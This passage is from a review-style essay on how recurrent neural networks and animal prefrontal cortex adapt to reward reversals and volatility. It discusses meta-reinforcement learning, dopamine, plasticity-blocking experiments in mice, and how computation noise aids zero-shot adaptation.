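Tuzsus and colleagues also fitted a decoder to predict the chosen arm from the network's hidden activity on the same trial. It was right on 99.6% of trials where the network stayed with the same arm and 70.2% of trials where it switched, compared with 25% by chance, so switches were not purely random. High accuracy is expected, however, because the network's output layer computes the choice probabilities from this same activity. The lower accuracy on switches mainly shows that the activity favoured one arm less strongly on those trials. Tuzsus and colleagues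 did not alter the activity, so their results describe what happens around a switch but do not identify its cause.

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, offer a way to compare update rules when rewards reverse. They express an agent's preference between two actions as

L = log(P(A₁)/P(A₂)),

and plot how much L changes on each trial against its current value, with a separate curve for each combination of action and outcome. They call this plot a phase portrait. In a reversal task, a reward for the less preferred action shifts the preference of a simple value learner a lot, because the prediction error is large. It shifts that of a confident Bayesian learner only a little.

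Ji-An and colleagues used this method on a reward-trained agent in a two-step task where the better end state sometimes reversed. The agent's portrait resembled that of a Bayesian learner that tracks only the probability that a given end state is the better one, rather than that of an agent that plans with learned values. Earlier work had treated such agents' prediction errors, and how often they repeat a choice after each kind of outcome, as evidence of model-based learning. Ji-An and colleagues point out that other strategies could produce the same patterns.

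The trained agent did not match the ideal Bayesian learner exactly. The ideal learner's next change in preference depends only on its current preference and the latest outcome. In the trained agent, the same preference and outcome could lead to a range of changes, which Ji-An and colleagues trace to how the network represents its past inputs. Foucault and Meyniel's networks also updated by different amounts from the same prediction, but this was correct in their task because the precision of the prediction varied. In the two-step task, the current preference is all the learner needs to keep from the past, so the extra influence of history is an imperfection.

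### A reversal in monkeys and in networks trained to copy a model

Kim, Chow and Averbeck (2025), in *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, followed individual reversals in brains and networks. Two monkeys chose between an option rewarded 70% of the time and one rewarded 30% of the time. The reward probabilities swapped once, near the middle of each 80-trial block. Electrodes recorded between 573 and 1,023 neurons at a time in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain.

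Kim and colleagues also trained 40 recurrent networks on shorter blocks, using a target behavior instead of reward as the training signal. After each block, a Bayesian model used the network's choices and rewards to estimate when the reversal had happened. Training then adjusted the network to keep choosing the initially better option until a few trials after that point and then switch abruptly. The researchers chose this target because earlier studies had found that a Bayesian model described how monkeys switch.

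In both the monkeys and the networks, they looked for the direction in the activity that best followed the probability of a reversal. Activity along this direction, x, changed from trial k to trial k + 1 roughly as

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + R,

where R was usually positive after a miss and negative after a reward. In a typical reversal, x therefore climbed as misses accumulated and reached its peak on the trial where the subject switched. On the following trial it fell, whatever the outcome had been.

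Detection and reset would produce roughly this pattern of gradual build-up followed by a drop, but other processes could too. For example, the value of the option the subject is currently choosing falls as misses accumulate and recovers after a successful switch. The negative of that value would also peak at the switch, without any estimate of reversal probability. The peak is also partly a result of the analysis, because Kim and colleagues selected the direction for its match to reversal probability.

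The recordings also showed that the activity can preserve information while it changes. It was stable before the options appeared, then changed rapidly while the monkey chose and waited for the outcome. Its course during the trial depended on where it started. A model given only the starting point predicted the rest with an average error of 13% of the size of the change in activity. The information survived because the activity followed different paths in trials with different estimates.

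Kim and colleagues then pushed the networks' activity just before a choice, either along the reversal direction, against it, or in a random direction as a control. Pushing against the reversal direction delayed the switch, most strongly on the trial when the network would otherwise have switched. Pushing along it on an earlier trial brought the switch forward. Both effects were larger than in the control and grew with the strength of the push. This activity therefore helps determine when the networks switch.

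Kim and colleagues did not run such a test in the monkeys but looked at natural fluctuations in activity instead. On the trial before a switch, when reversal activity was above its average, choice activity tended to be below its average, which indicated a weaker preference for the old option. This pattern is consistent with the network results, but something else could have driven both kinds of activity.

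It is also uncertain whether the monkeys were inferring reversals. Ji-An and colleagues fitted very small networks to the choices of two monkeys in a task of the same design, with 80-trial blocks, the same reward probabilities and one reversal near the middle of each block. The networks predicted the choices better than the Bayesian models tested. In the phase portrait of a one-unit network, an unrewarded choice moved the preference towards indifference, whereas a Bayesian learner would have treated it as evidence for the other option. The monkeys' behaviour therefore looked more like value learning, although the effective learning rate changed with the strength of the preference. If the monkeys were learning values, the similarity between cortex and Kim and colleagues' networks is weak evidence that they share a mechanism, because Kim and colleagues' networks had learned to copy a different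 strategy.

### Is there a separate change detector?

None of these studies has found a change detector, a signal that marks a change and triggers a reset separately from the ordinary updating of estimates. Kim and colleagues' reversal activity comes closest, since it builds up over several trials and affects when the networks switch. But a signal can affect a switch without erasing old evidence. Each block in their task also contained only one reversal, so the networks never had to prepare for a second.

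In another experiment, Foucault and Meyniel used the task with two hidden probabilities. They trained some networks on sequences where both probabilities always jumped on the same step, and others on sequences where they jumped independently. They then showed each network a surprisingly long run of 1s, which gives direct evidence about what follows a 1 but not about what follows a 0. The networks trained on linked jumps still changed their predictions for what follows a 0 more than the others did. This difference appeared only with the full design.

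The uncertainty of each estimate alone can't explain this. Some part of the activity must pass evidence that a change has occurred from one estimate to the other. The networks learned to do this even though linking the jumps made very little difference to overall accuracy. But Foucault and Meyniel measured only the networks' predictions in this experiment and did not locate the signal responsible.

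The signal could well be gradual. In the example with six misses, the Bayesian learner's probability that a change has happened is 6% after the first miss, 27% after the second, 61% after the third and 85% after the fourth, so no single trial counts as the detection. A network could spread this probability over the same units that hold its estimate and precision, in which case it would have no separate detector.

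No one has run a test like Foucault and Meyniel's on any of the reward-trained agents discussed here, including those of Alver and Precup. Such a test could also look for a detector by suppressing the candidate signal just after a reversal in an agent with frozen weights. If the signal triggers a reset, the agent should still make small updates after each miss but no longer make the sudden jump.

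## The prefrontal cortex as such a learner, and the animal evidence

Neuroscientists usually explain learning from reward through dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release. These neurons briefly become more active when a reward is better than expected and less active when it is worse, much like the prediction error r − V in the delta rule. In the standard account, this signal strengthens or weakens the synapses (connections between neurons) that led to the action, which corresponds to changing the weights of an artificial network.

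Two findings fit the account poorly. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex carry information about recent choices, recent rewards and the current value of each option, as though this region had its own learning procedure. Dopamine signals also reflect facts about a task that a simple record of rewarded actions would not contain. To explain both findings, Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018), with colleagues at DeepMind, proposed in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* that dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, and that the trained cortex then learns quickly through its activity.

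### Three premises and a consequence

The theory starts from three premises, all of which earlier researchers had proposed:

- The prefrontal cortex forms a recurrent network with the parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus, deeper in the brain, that it connects to. This network receives perceptions and information about recent actions and rewards, and it produces actions and estimates of value.
- Dopamine adjusts the synapses of this network by model-free reinforcement learning.
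- The animal lives among related tasks, so it has to keep adapting.

Under these conditions, an outer loop produces an inner loop in an artificial network. If a brain meets them, a second learning procedure should arise in its neural activity without a dedicated mechanism. Dopamine would shape the synapses over a long series of tasks, and the activity would adapt to each reversal within a task.

The argument shows that the three conditions are enough, but the brain may not meet them. The premise about related tasks is the safest, at least in the laboratory, where an animal may go through dozens of reversals of the same two options. The premise about anatomy is broadly accepted, although Wang and Kurth-Nelson simplified the anatomy drastically by modelling the whole prefrontal network as a single 48-unit LSTM in most of their simulations. The premise about dopamine is the most open to doubt,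 because other signals could also train a recurrent network.

### Simulating the volatility experiment

Wang and Kurth-Nelson tested the theory by training networks on tasks from published experiments and comparing the networks with the animals or people in those experiments. One of the tasks was the volatility task of Behrens and colleagues, in which people learned faster when payoffs changed more often.

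The network trained on 40,000 episodes of 200 trials. Within an episode, the task could switch between two modes without any signal. In the stable mode, the two options gave a reward with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. In the volatile mode, one option always gave a reward and the other never did, and they swapped with probability 0.2 on each trial. An unrewarded choice in the volatile mode therefore meant the agent had chosen the wrong option, whereas in the stable mode even the better option went unrewarded one time in four.

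This design gives a network a strong incentive to tell the modes apart. Wang and Kurth-Nelson chose it because adjusting the learning rate earns less extra reward under the model that Behrens and colleagues used. They report similar results after training on that model but don't show the data.

They then froze the weights and ran 400 episodes based on the human experiment. Each had 100 stable trials and 100 volatile ones, in either order. In the volatile half, the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2 and swapped every 25 trials. When they fitted a delta rule to moving windows of ten trials, the learning rate was higher in the volatile blocks, as it had been for people. The result held across eight networks trained from different random starting points.

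As with the 2016 experiment, a belief update with a fixed hazard rate could produce higher fitted rates in volatile blocks. The 2018 paper adds evidence from the hidden state, where the activity of 37% of the units differed significantly between stable and volatile periods after allowing for the previous reward, the next choice and the current reward probability. A weighted sum of the units could also approximate an ideal Bayesian learner's estimate of volatility. Behrens and colleagues had found that activity in the human dorsal cingulate, a part of the prefrontal cortex, followed such an estimate.

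But the activity of a unit that responded only to uncertainty, or to the number of misses over the last ten trials, would probably also differ between the two kinds of period. The brain scans have the same ambiguity. Wang and Kurth-Nelson did not alter the units' activity to test whether it affected the learning rate.

They also stress that the fitted learning rates were orders of magnitude larger than the rate of 0.00005 used to adjust the weights during training. This comparison means little, because one rate scales changes in weights and the other scales changes in an estimate of value. The frozen weights are much better evidence that the two learning procedures are separate.

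### Other changing rewards

In another task, which researchers had used with monkeys, an option becomes more likely to give a reward the longer the animal leaves it alone. If its base probability is p₀ and the animal has passed it over for n trials, its reward probability is

1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹.

With base probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the poorer option's reward probability rises to 0.41 after four trials without being chosen, so it becomes worth choosing. Monkeys divide their choices roughly in proportion to the rewards each option has given. The network, with its weights frozen, did the same, including for base probabilities that Wang and Kurth-Nelson had held back from training. Its units carried information about the last choice, the last reward and the current value, as neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex did.

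Another simulation addresses the puzzling dopamine signals. In the task, only one of two targets gives juice, and the targets occasionally swap roles. After a monkey discovers a swap at one target, its dopamine neurons respond differently the next time the other target appears, even though the monkey hasn't tried that target since the swap. The standard account doesn't easily explain this, because no new outcome has changed the synapses for that target. In the model, the expected value in the prediction error comes from the recurrent network, so when the network's activity changes to reflect the swap, the predictions for both targets change together.

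Wang and Kurth-Nelson also considered that dopamine might carry information about recent rewards to the cortex. They gave a network the prediction error as an input and artificially raised or lowered it while the weights stayed frozen. The network's preference between a safe and a risky option shifted, much as rats' preferences had when experimenters stimulated or blocked dopamine. The simulation shows that dopamine could produce this behaviour by directly affecting activity, although researchers usually take experiments like those in rats as evidence that it changes synapses.

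All of these simulations reproduce known results, and they were meant to match those results qualitatively rather than fit the numbers closely. They show that one kind of network can account for many findings. Testing whether a brain divides learning between synapses and activity in this way would require experiments that interfere with one and leave the other alone.

### Blocking plasticity in mice

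Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, ran such experiments on mice that licked one of two spouts for water. On each trial, a program loaded water into one spout with probability 0.6 and into the other with probability 0.1, or with probabilities 0.525 and 0.175. The probabilities changed every 60 to 80 trials without a signal. Water stayed in a spout until the mouse collected it. Over many daily sessions, the mice learned to follow the side that had recently given more water.

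Hattori and colleagues trained five artificial networks on the same task. Each had 100 simple recurrent units without the gates of an LSTM. Its weights changed only at the end of each 500-trial session, so any learning within a session had to take place in the network's activity. The networks also learned to follow recent rewards. Unlike the mice, they learned to alternate between the spouts, which helps because a spout that hasn't been chosen recently is more likely to hold water.

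The experiments on the mice concerned the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes. Synapses there need an enzyme called CaMKII to strengthen. Hattori and colleagues made the neurons produce a CaMKII inhibitor that blue light switches on, and shone the light for three seconds after every choice. The inhibitor stops synapses from strengthening but leaves earlier changes in place. In other mice, they used light to silence the region itself on about 13% of trials, from shortly after one choice until the next. The effects were as follows:

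| Intervention in the orbitofrontal cortex | Effect on the use of recent rewards |
|---|---|
| Blocking plasticity throughout 30 training sessions | None in the first 5 sessions, then slower improvement than in control mice |
| Blocking plasticity in expert mice | No detectable change |
| Silencing activity in expert mice | Largely lost on the next choice, mostly restored on the trials after it |

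Blocking plasticity did not impair the expert mice, although they still had to notice each change in the probabilities. They were therefore probably not keeping track of the better spout by strengthening orbitofrontal synapses after each reward. The light was strong enough to affect learning, since the first group improved more slowly. The results suggest that the mice needed plasticity in this region to learn their strategy efficiently, and needed its activity to carry the strategy out. Similarly, a meta-trained network learns its strategy through changes to its weights and carries it out through changes in its hidden state.

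The inhibitor had no detectable effect in expert mice, but only five were tested, so a small contribution from plasticity could have gone unnoticed. Hattori and colleagues also note that the inhibitor leaves other forms of plasticity intact, including brief changes in how much transmitter a synapse releases. They blocked plasticity in only one region, so synapses elsewhere, such as in the basal ganglia, could have kept changing from trial to trial.

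The recovery after silencing is harder to explain if the memory is held only in orbitofrontal activity. Silencing a region for several seconds should erase any memory held in its activity, and the mouse should then have to rebuild its estimate over several trials. Instead, the influence of earlier rewards largely returned on the following trials. Unless the silencing was incomplete, some record of past rewards must have survived in other regions or in synapses. Hattori and colleagues suggest that other regions help maintain values. In their artificial networks, they silenced 30% of the units for a single step, which left the other units to carry the record.

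They also followed the same groups of neurons over weeks of training. In both mice and networks, the pattern of activity that represented value was unstable early on and stabilized as the strategy did. However, information about which side was better grew stronger during training in the networks but not in the mice, even though this comparison should drive the choice. The orbitofrontal cortex may therefore perform only part of the computation that a single network performs in the model.

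### Rats learning a rule about rewards

Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, looked at how the updating changes while an animal learns to learn. Four rats foraged in a maze with three patches, each with two reward ports. The rats first learned to find the best patch when reward probabilities were stable for 60 trials at a time. The researchers then introduced a new rule under which staying in a patch made its ports less and less likely to give a reward, and moving to another patch restored them.

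On the first day with this rule, the rats tended to stay in a patch until the rewards stopped. By the fifth to seventh day, they often left a good patch, briefly visited a poorer one and returned, even when the poorer patch had just given a reward. A learner that only strengthens rewarded choices would not do this. The rats had learned that a reward was now little help in deciding whether to stay.

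Sun and colleagues recorded from up to 500 neurons at a time in the medial prefrontal cortex. From this activity they estimated a "switch value", which is high when leaving the current patch looks attractive. Early in learning, a reward in a newly entered patch lowered the switch value, as the delta rule predicts. Later in learning, the switch value rose after the first visit even if that visit had brought a reward. In three of the four rats, it also came to drop more sharply when the rat entered a new patch, before the rat knew whether it would get a reward there. The activity thus seemed to reflect the patch's recovery in advance.

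This is close to what the theory predicts, because the same outcome changed the activity differently once the rats had learned the rule. On average, single neurons represented value as strongly as before. The switch values came from a model fitted to the rats' choices, and changes in that model as the rats' strategy changed could have influenced the comparison. But Sun and colleagues found similar changes when they sorted trials by how soon the rat would leave the patch instead of by the model's values.

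They did not examine synapses, so the new patterns could result from changed connections within the medial prefrontal cortex or from changed input from other regions.

### Adapting before any feedback

An animal that adapts before it receives any feedback can't be relying on reward-driven changes to its synapses. *Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference* (Schwarcz, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates such adaptation in mice, using a task in which the reliability of a cue changed but the reward rule stayed the same.

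Each trial began in an "unsafe" state and moved to a "safe" state at an unpredictable moment. A mouse got water if it licked in the safe state, but licking too early ended the trial without water. In the safe state, the mouse heard a continuous tone. In the unsafe state, each fifth of a second contained a misleading tone with probability θ and was otherwise silent. θ changed between blocks of trials without warning. When θ is high, a mouse should wait through a longer stretch of tone before it licks.

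The mice waited longer when θ was higher. On the first trial after a change, their waiting times already matched the new block better than the old one, before they had received any outcome in the new block. A separate group of seven mice did not make this first-trial adjustment when they began the task with changing blocks, but did after long practice. The mice therefore learned to adapt quickly, as the theory requires.

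Schwarcz and colleagues trained ten LSTM networks on the task by reinforcement learning. The networks earned nearly as much as an ideal Bayesian agent and also adjusted on the first trial. They had picked up a subtle feature of the ideal solution as well. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, and a trial starts with five stretches of tone and then a silence. The silence proves that the state is still unsafe, so all five tones were misleading. That makes θ = 0.7 more likely by a factor of

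(0.7⁵ × 0.3) / (0.3⁵ × 0.7) ≈ 30.

After a silence, the activity that represented θ in the networks rose, as it should, whereas a simple running average of the tones would lower its estimate of θ.

Networks with random, untrained recurrent weights performed poorly, even though a decoder could read both the state and θ from their activity almost as well as from trained networks. This is another case in which information could be decoded from a network's activity but did not help the network perform the task.

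Schwarcz and colleagues did not record from the mice's brains, so they could compare mice and networks only by behaviour. They acknowledge that many mechanisms can produce behaviour that looks Bayesian, and that a network without recurrent connections could probably solve the task if it received a long enough stretch of recent sounds at once. The experiment also concerns cues, whereas adapting to a change in reward probabilities always requires some outcomes. It is therefore good evidence that mice can adapt through inference, but weaker evidence of how they track changing rewards.

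### Could synapses do the fast learning?

Changes in synapses could also produce the learning that the theory attributes to activity. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a model in which each synapse is either weak or strong, and the share of strong synapses, V, represents an option's value. Suppose a reward makes a fraction α of the weak synapses strong, and an unrewarded choice makes the same fraction of the strong ones weak. V then rises by α(1 − V) or falls by αV, which is the delta rule. If the synapses are also metaplastic, meaning that past rewards affect how readily they change, the learning rate can vary. Such a model could adjust to changing rewards without holding any estimate in its activity.

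Slow training can also produce fast synaptic change. In *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, Miconi and Kay (2023) trained networks whose synapses kept changing during each task, controlled by a signal the network produced. The networks learned to work out the order of unfamiliar items from pairs of them. These networks have an outer loop and an inner loop, but the inner loop includes weight changes. If brains work this way, Wang and Kurth-Nelson would be right about the two levels of learning but wrong about where the faster one takes place.

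One reply is that synapses may not change quickly enough. *Fast learning without synaptic plasticity in spiking neural networks* (2024) notes that many models assume synaptic changes take effect immediately, which conflicts with experimental data on one well-studied form of plasticity. Its simulated networks learned within a few trials while their synapses stayed fixed. They stored information partly in a slow process inside each neuron that makes it fire less readily after it has been active. In an artificial network, this process would be part of the hidden state, but an experimenter who recorded only neural firing could miss it.

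The experiment on expert mice counts against one kind of synaptic change in one region. To rule out synaptic change more convincingly, researchers would also have to block faster forms of plasticity without disturbing the activity that depends on the same synapses. That is difficult because a brief change in transmitter release also alters how signals pass through the circuit.

### Training without backpropagation through time

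The artificial networks in these studies learned by backpropagation through time, which traces the effect of each weight back through all the earlier steps. A real synapse doesn't have that information. This is a problem for the theory only if no biologically realistic rule can produce the same kind of learner.

van den Berg, Roelfsema and Bohte (2024), in *Biologically plausible gated recurrent neural networks for working memory and learning-to-learn*, developed such a rule in a model called RECOLLECT. As in the gated recurrent unit, a single gate, k, sets how much old activity each memory unit keeps and how much new content it adds. Every synapse that supplies new content keeps a running trace of its influence on the unit's activity. On each step, the trace shrinks by the factor k, just as the old memory does, and the synapse's latest influence is added in proportion to 1 − k. A feedback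 signal from the chosen action marks the synapses that contributed to it. When the outcome arrives, a prediction error reaches all synapses, and the marked ones change. The calculation runs forwards in time and uses only what is available at each synapse.

van den Berg and colleagues tested the model on two levers that gave a reward with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. After every 100 trials, the program assigned the probabilities to the levers again at random. With frozen weights, the median network chose the better lever on 94.9% of trials. An example network reached 97.2%, compared with 98.5% for the LSTM in the 2016 work. RECOLLECT had only five memory units, and its memory did not reset between episodes, so it had to learn to let go of old evidence.

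However, the network received a signal at the end of each episode. In a version where the levers always swapped after 100 trials, the median network made 99 poor choices in 300 episodes with this signal and 3,661 without it. The rate without the signal, about 12 per episode, is a more realistic measure of how well the network tracks unannounced changes.

The rule matches backpropagation through time exactly only because the memory units have no connections to one another's gates and inputs. Without such connections, each gate depends on the latest action, reward and end-of-episode signal, and cannot directly use information about whether earlier rewards were stable or volatile. Foucault and Meyniel found that networks needed lateral connections to weight outcomes by uncertainty. Van den Berg and colleagues say that their rule also works approximately with these connections, but they did not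 test it. RECOLLECT shows that a local rule can train a network to handle reversals, but such a rule has not yet been shown to train a network to adjust its learning rate to volatility.

### What trains the cortex?

Even strong similarities between brains and networks don't show how the brain acquired its solution. For example, Kim and colleagues found similar reversal activity in monkeys and in networks trained to copy a target behaviour, with no training on reward.

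*Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton, 2024) provides direct evidence on the role of dopamine. Mice made a choice that usually led to one of two reward ports, and the better port changed from time to time. Dopamine recordings, unlike behaviour alone, could show whether the mice learned a separate value for each port or inferred a single hidden state. After a reward at one port, the dopamine response to the other port on the next trial was lower, as expected if the mice knew that only one port was good at a time.

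The researchers then activated or inhibited dopamine neurons at the moment of the outcome. Neither affected the mice's later choices, although rewards themselves had a strong effect. This supports the idea that trained animals adapt without dopamine-driven changes to their synapses. It also counts against the idea that dopamine carries information about rewards to the cortex, at least in this task. Wang and Kurth-Nelson's theory doesn't require dopamine to do this, because the taste of a reward could carry the same information.

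But Blanco-Pozo and colleagues explain their results with a model in which dopamine trains only the basal ganglia, not the cortex. The recurrent network that represents the cortex instead learns by predicting what the animal will observe next, and the basal ganglia choose actions based on its estimate of the hidden state. This model also adapts quickly through changes in activity, and it resembles the agents of Kuo and colleagues that learned to predict as well as to earn reward.

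Wang and Kurth-Nelson predicted that disrupting dopamine during initial training would prevent animals from developing behaviour that reflects the structure of a task. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues used highly trained mice, so they did not test this. Behaviour alone might not distinguish the two accounts, because on both, an animal without normal dopamine signals would have trouble learning which actions to take. But if prediction trains the cortex, recordings from such an animal should still show activity that follows the hidden state, even though the animal fails to act on it.

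## Agents trained without any change and tested with one

Wang and colleagues trained their restless bandit agents on payoffs that jumped. An agent trained only on fixed payoffs gets no chance to learn that they can change. In *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, Findling and Wyart (2024) trained agents on fixed payoffs and then tested them on reversals. Ordinary networks barely adapted, but networks with random noise in their recurrent units adapted quickly and "zero-shot", meaning without any training on reversals.

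### Fixed payoffs in training, a reversal in the test

The agents were simple recurrent networks with 48 units and no gates. On each trial, a network received its last action and the reward that followed, which was 1 for a win and −1 for a miss. In every training game, one arm won with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. The better arm was picked at random for each game and stayed the same until the game ended. Findling and Wyart used REINFORCE to train 50 networks per condition, each for 50,000 games of 100 trials, and then froze the weights.

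The conditions differed in computation noise. The program added a random number to each unit's summed input before the unit applied its squashing function:

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b + σzₜ).

Here zₜ contains an independent standard normal draw for each unit, and σ sets the size of the noise. Networks with σ = 0 are called exact. Each noisy state feeds into the next, so the noise can build up over a game. *Noise in Cognition* makes a similar distinction for people, separating computational noise from errors in perceiving a stimulus and errors in responding. Computational noise arises between perception and response and can accumulate as evidence comes in.

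The test games had 50 trials, and the arms' payoffs swapped halfway through. On fixed payoffs, exact and noisy networks both performed optimally. After the swap, the exact networks largely stuck with the old arm, while networks with σ of about 0.5 soon moved to the new one. Networks with much less or much more noise did worse on this test.

The exact networks had not failed at the task they were trained for. An ideal learner trained without swaps would also have kept choosing the old arm for about another 25 trials, by which time the test game is over. Training games almost never included a long run of unrewarded choices late in the game, so the training score could not be used to predict which networks would cope with a swap.

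Findling and Wyart also found one direction in the networks' recurrent activity that tracked the last reward and another that tracked the current choice. After the swap, activity along the reward direction changed sign in both kinds of network. In the noisy networks, activity along the choice direction then shifted too. In the exact networks it hardly changed, so the misses affected their internal activity but had little effect on their choices.

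A network can easily register a miss, because the last reward is one of its inputs. The finding therefore doesn't show that the exact networks treated the misses as surprising.

In a further test, the networks played 100-trial games in which the arms had reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 that swapped every 25 trials. They also played games with the same probabilities and no swaps. The noisy networks did much better than the exact ones when the probabilities swapped. Findling and Wyart then fitted a delta rule to the choices, and only the noisy networks had a higher effective learning rate in games with swaps than in games without them.

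After training on the volatile games, exact and noisy networks performed about equally well, and both raised their effective learning rates when payoffs were volatile. Either noise or training on changing payoffs can therefore produce this behaviour.

### Other kinds of noise, and noise that stops after training

Engineers often add randomness or penalties during training so that a network doesn't fit its training data too closely. Any such method might have helped with reversals, so Findling and Wyart tried four others:

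- dropout, which switches off a random share of the units
- input noise, which adds random errors to the reward the network receives
- a penalty on large recurrent weights
- an entropy bonus, which favours varied choices during training

None of them matched computation noise on the volatile bandit. Networks with dropout did clearly better on the reversal task, and did best when dropout switched off half the units. The entropy bonus gave no benefit, even though a network that chooses more randomly should sometimes try the other arm after a swap and win. Apparently these chance wins weren't enough to make the networks switch to the better arm.

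A second task produced a similar ranking. Each of eight symbols predicted which of two actions would bring a reward, with differing reliability. In training, a network saw the same symbol five times before choosing, but in the test it had to combine a sequence of different symbols. Exact networks used only the first symbol, and neither the weight penalty nor the entropy bonus changed this. Networks with the best level of computation noise were right 87.3% of the time, compared with 84.7% for the best level of dropout and 91.9% for the ideal Bayesian learner.

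Findling and Wyart then switched off the computation noise in trained networks without changing the weights. Reversals became slower, and accuracy on the symbol task fell sharply. Switching off dropout improved performance. They conclude that dropout only helps training find better weights, whereas computation noise also helps while the network is running.

Dropout is an imperfect control for computation noise in the bandit task, because the program picked the units to switch off at the start of each game and left them off until the end. Unlike computation noise, dropout therefore added no variation from one trial to the next. A version that picked new units on every trial would be a closer control.

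Switching the noise off after training made networks that had trained on volatile games better at those games. So leaving the noise on helped when the test contained a kind of change that was missing from training, but hurt when training had already included it.

### How noise could free a settled choice

Findling and Wyart explain the effect through attractors, which are patterns of activity that a network returns to after a small disturbance. A network that has settled on the left arm is in one attractor, and it has to leave it to choose the right arm. Their explanation runs as follows:

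1. After a swap, the network gets a miss where it had been getting wins, and its activity changes by a large amount.
2. The effect of the noise on the network as a whole grows with the size of this update.
3. The larger disturbance pushes the activity out of the attractor that held the old choice.
4. The network tries the other arm, wins, and settles there.

The second step is the least obvious, since σ was the same on every trial. To test it, Findling and Wyart measured activity along the direction that separates the two choices and compared the size of each update with the deviation that the noise caused. Larger updates came with larger deviations. This relationship did not appear when they added noise to networks trained without it, so training under noise must have shaped the relationship.

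On a bandit task with drifting reward probabilities, the model that best fitted the networks' choices was a delta rule with a random error proportional to the prediction error. Psychologists call this random error Weber noise. Its typical size was 0.20 times the prediction error in the networks and 0.25 times in 29 people from an earlier laboratory study.

Findling and Wyart leave open what makes the noise grow with the update, but they suggest trying other squashing functions. The one they used, tanh, could be part of the answer, as a single unit can illustrate. Let its activity follow

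h ← tanh(2h + 0.4e + noise),

where e is 1 if the last outcome favoured the left arm and −1 if it favoured the right. The agent chooses left whenever h is above 0. After a run of wins on the left, h settles at 0.98. Then the arms swap and the left arm keeps missing. Without noise, h falls to 0.87 and stays there however many misses follow. The misses have changed the activity, but the agent goes on choosing left. Only if h dropped below 0.43 would further misses carry it the rest of the way.

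If noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added, then once h has fallen to 0.87, each trial has about a 4% chance of a single disturbance large enough to take it below 0.43. Several smaller disturbances in a row can do the same. While the left arm is still winning, the chance that one disturbance changes the choice is less than one in ten million. The tanh curve is also much flatter near its extremes, so a small disturbance moves h about seven times as far at 0.87 as at 0.98. Noise of constant size therefore has more effect after misses than after wins.

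### Detecting a change or escaping a choice

The single unit switches after a swap and almost never otherwise, because it leaves its current state more easily when outcomes are bad. Nothing in it estimates how often the arms swap or signals that a swap has happened. The noisy networks might work the same way, or they might accumulate evidence of a change. Kim and colleagues draw a related contrast between movement among attractors and statistical inference of a reversal, which requires knowledge of the task's structure.

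The higher learning rate in volatile games doesn't show whether the network estimates volatility. As in the earlier volatility experiments, the fitted α could rise without such an estimate. Switching choices after several misses in a row would probably be enough to raise it.

When Findling and Wyart removed the noise, reversals became slower. This favours escape as the explanation, because if the networks were computing the probability of a change, random errors in the computation should mostly make the answer worse, and removing them should help. The networks still reversed without noise, so the weights they learned under noise must also make the old choice easier to give up.

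Agents that never see a reversal in training could plausibly still learn to discount old rewards. Noise corrupts whatever a network has stored, and it accumulates as the information ages. A network with an unreliable memory therefore does better if it keeps updating its estimates from new outcomes, even when the arms never change. Its situation is much like that of a network with a perfect memory and changing arms.

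An experimenter could separate escape from detection by giving one frozen network the same sequence of misses many times, with new noise each time. A network that detects changes should switch after about the same number of misses on every run. One that escapes by chance should switch at widely varying times, with a roughly constant chance of switching on each trial once the misses have moved its activity.

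Tuzsus and colleagues recorded hidden activity in networks choosing among four drifting arms. The networks switched mostly when no arm was strongly favoured, which is consistent with escape, but the switches were partly predictable, so noise alone did not determine which arm they chose next. Findling and Wyart's experiments could not address this choice because they used only two arms, so leaving one always meant going to the other.

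### Noise that a network has come to rely on

A network could also do worse without noise simply because it was trained with noise. Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026), in *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, trained networks with noise and then tested them at many noise levels. The networks did best at or near the training level, and removing the noise made them worse. This held for networks that computed a simple mathematical function and for one that steered a particle through a maze.

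The cause was a shift in the units' average activity. The units passed on positive inputs almost unchanged and cut off negative ones. If a unit's summed input averages 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the unit keeps the upward disturbances and cuts off the downward ones, so its average activity is about 0.04, compared with 0 without noise. Training adjusts the weights to compensate for this shift, and the compensation causes errors when the noise is removed. In the maze, the particle consistently stopped short of its destination.

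Eckstein and Srinivasan confirmed this by calculating how far the noise moved the networks' resting states. The shifts approximately predicted the errors that the networks made without noise. The preference appeared only when the noise entered before the squashing function. When they added it afterwards, the networks performed best with no noise. They describe the preference as overfitting to the noise, and distinguish it from stochastic resonance, in which noise helps a system cross a threshold.

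Findling and Wyart also added their noise before the squashing function. With tanh, this noise moves a unit's average activity towards zero. A unit whose summed input is 1 has an activity of 0.76 without noise and 0.69 on average with σ = 0.5. Removing the noise would therefore make a settled pattern of activity more extreme and harder to leave, even if random fluctuations had played no part in the reversals.

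One of Findling and Wyart's own results counts against the idea that the networks only came to rely on the noise level they trained with. In that case, removing the noise should also have hurt networks trained on volatile games, but it helped them. However, choosing between two arms only requires activity on the correct side of a boundary, so a small shift in activity might slow down an unfamiliar reversal without harming those networks. One could test this by removing the randomness but keeping its average effect, giving each unit the mean activity it would have had under noise. If reversals were still slower than with real noise, the randomness itself would have to matter.

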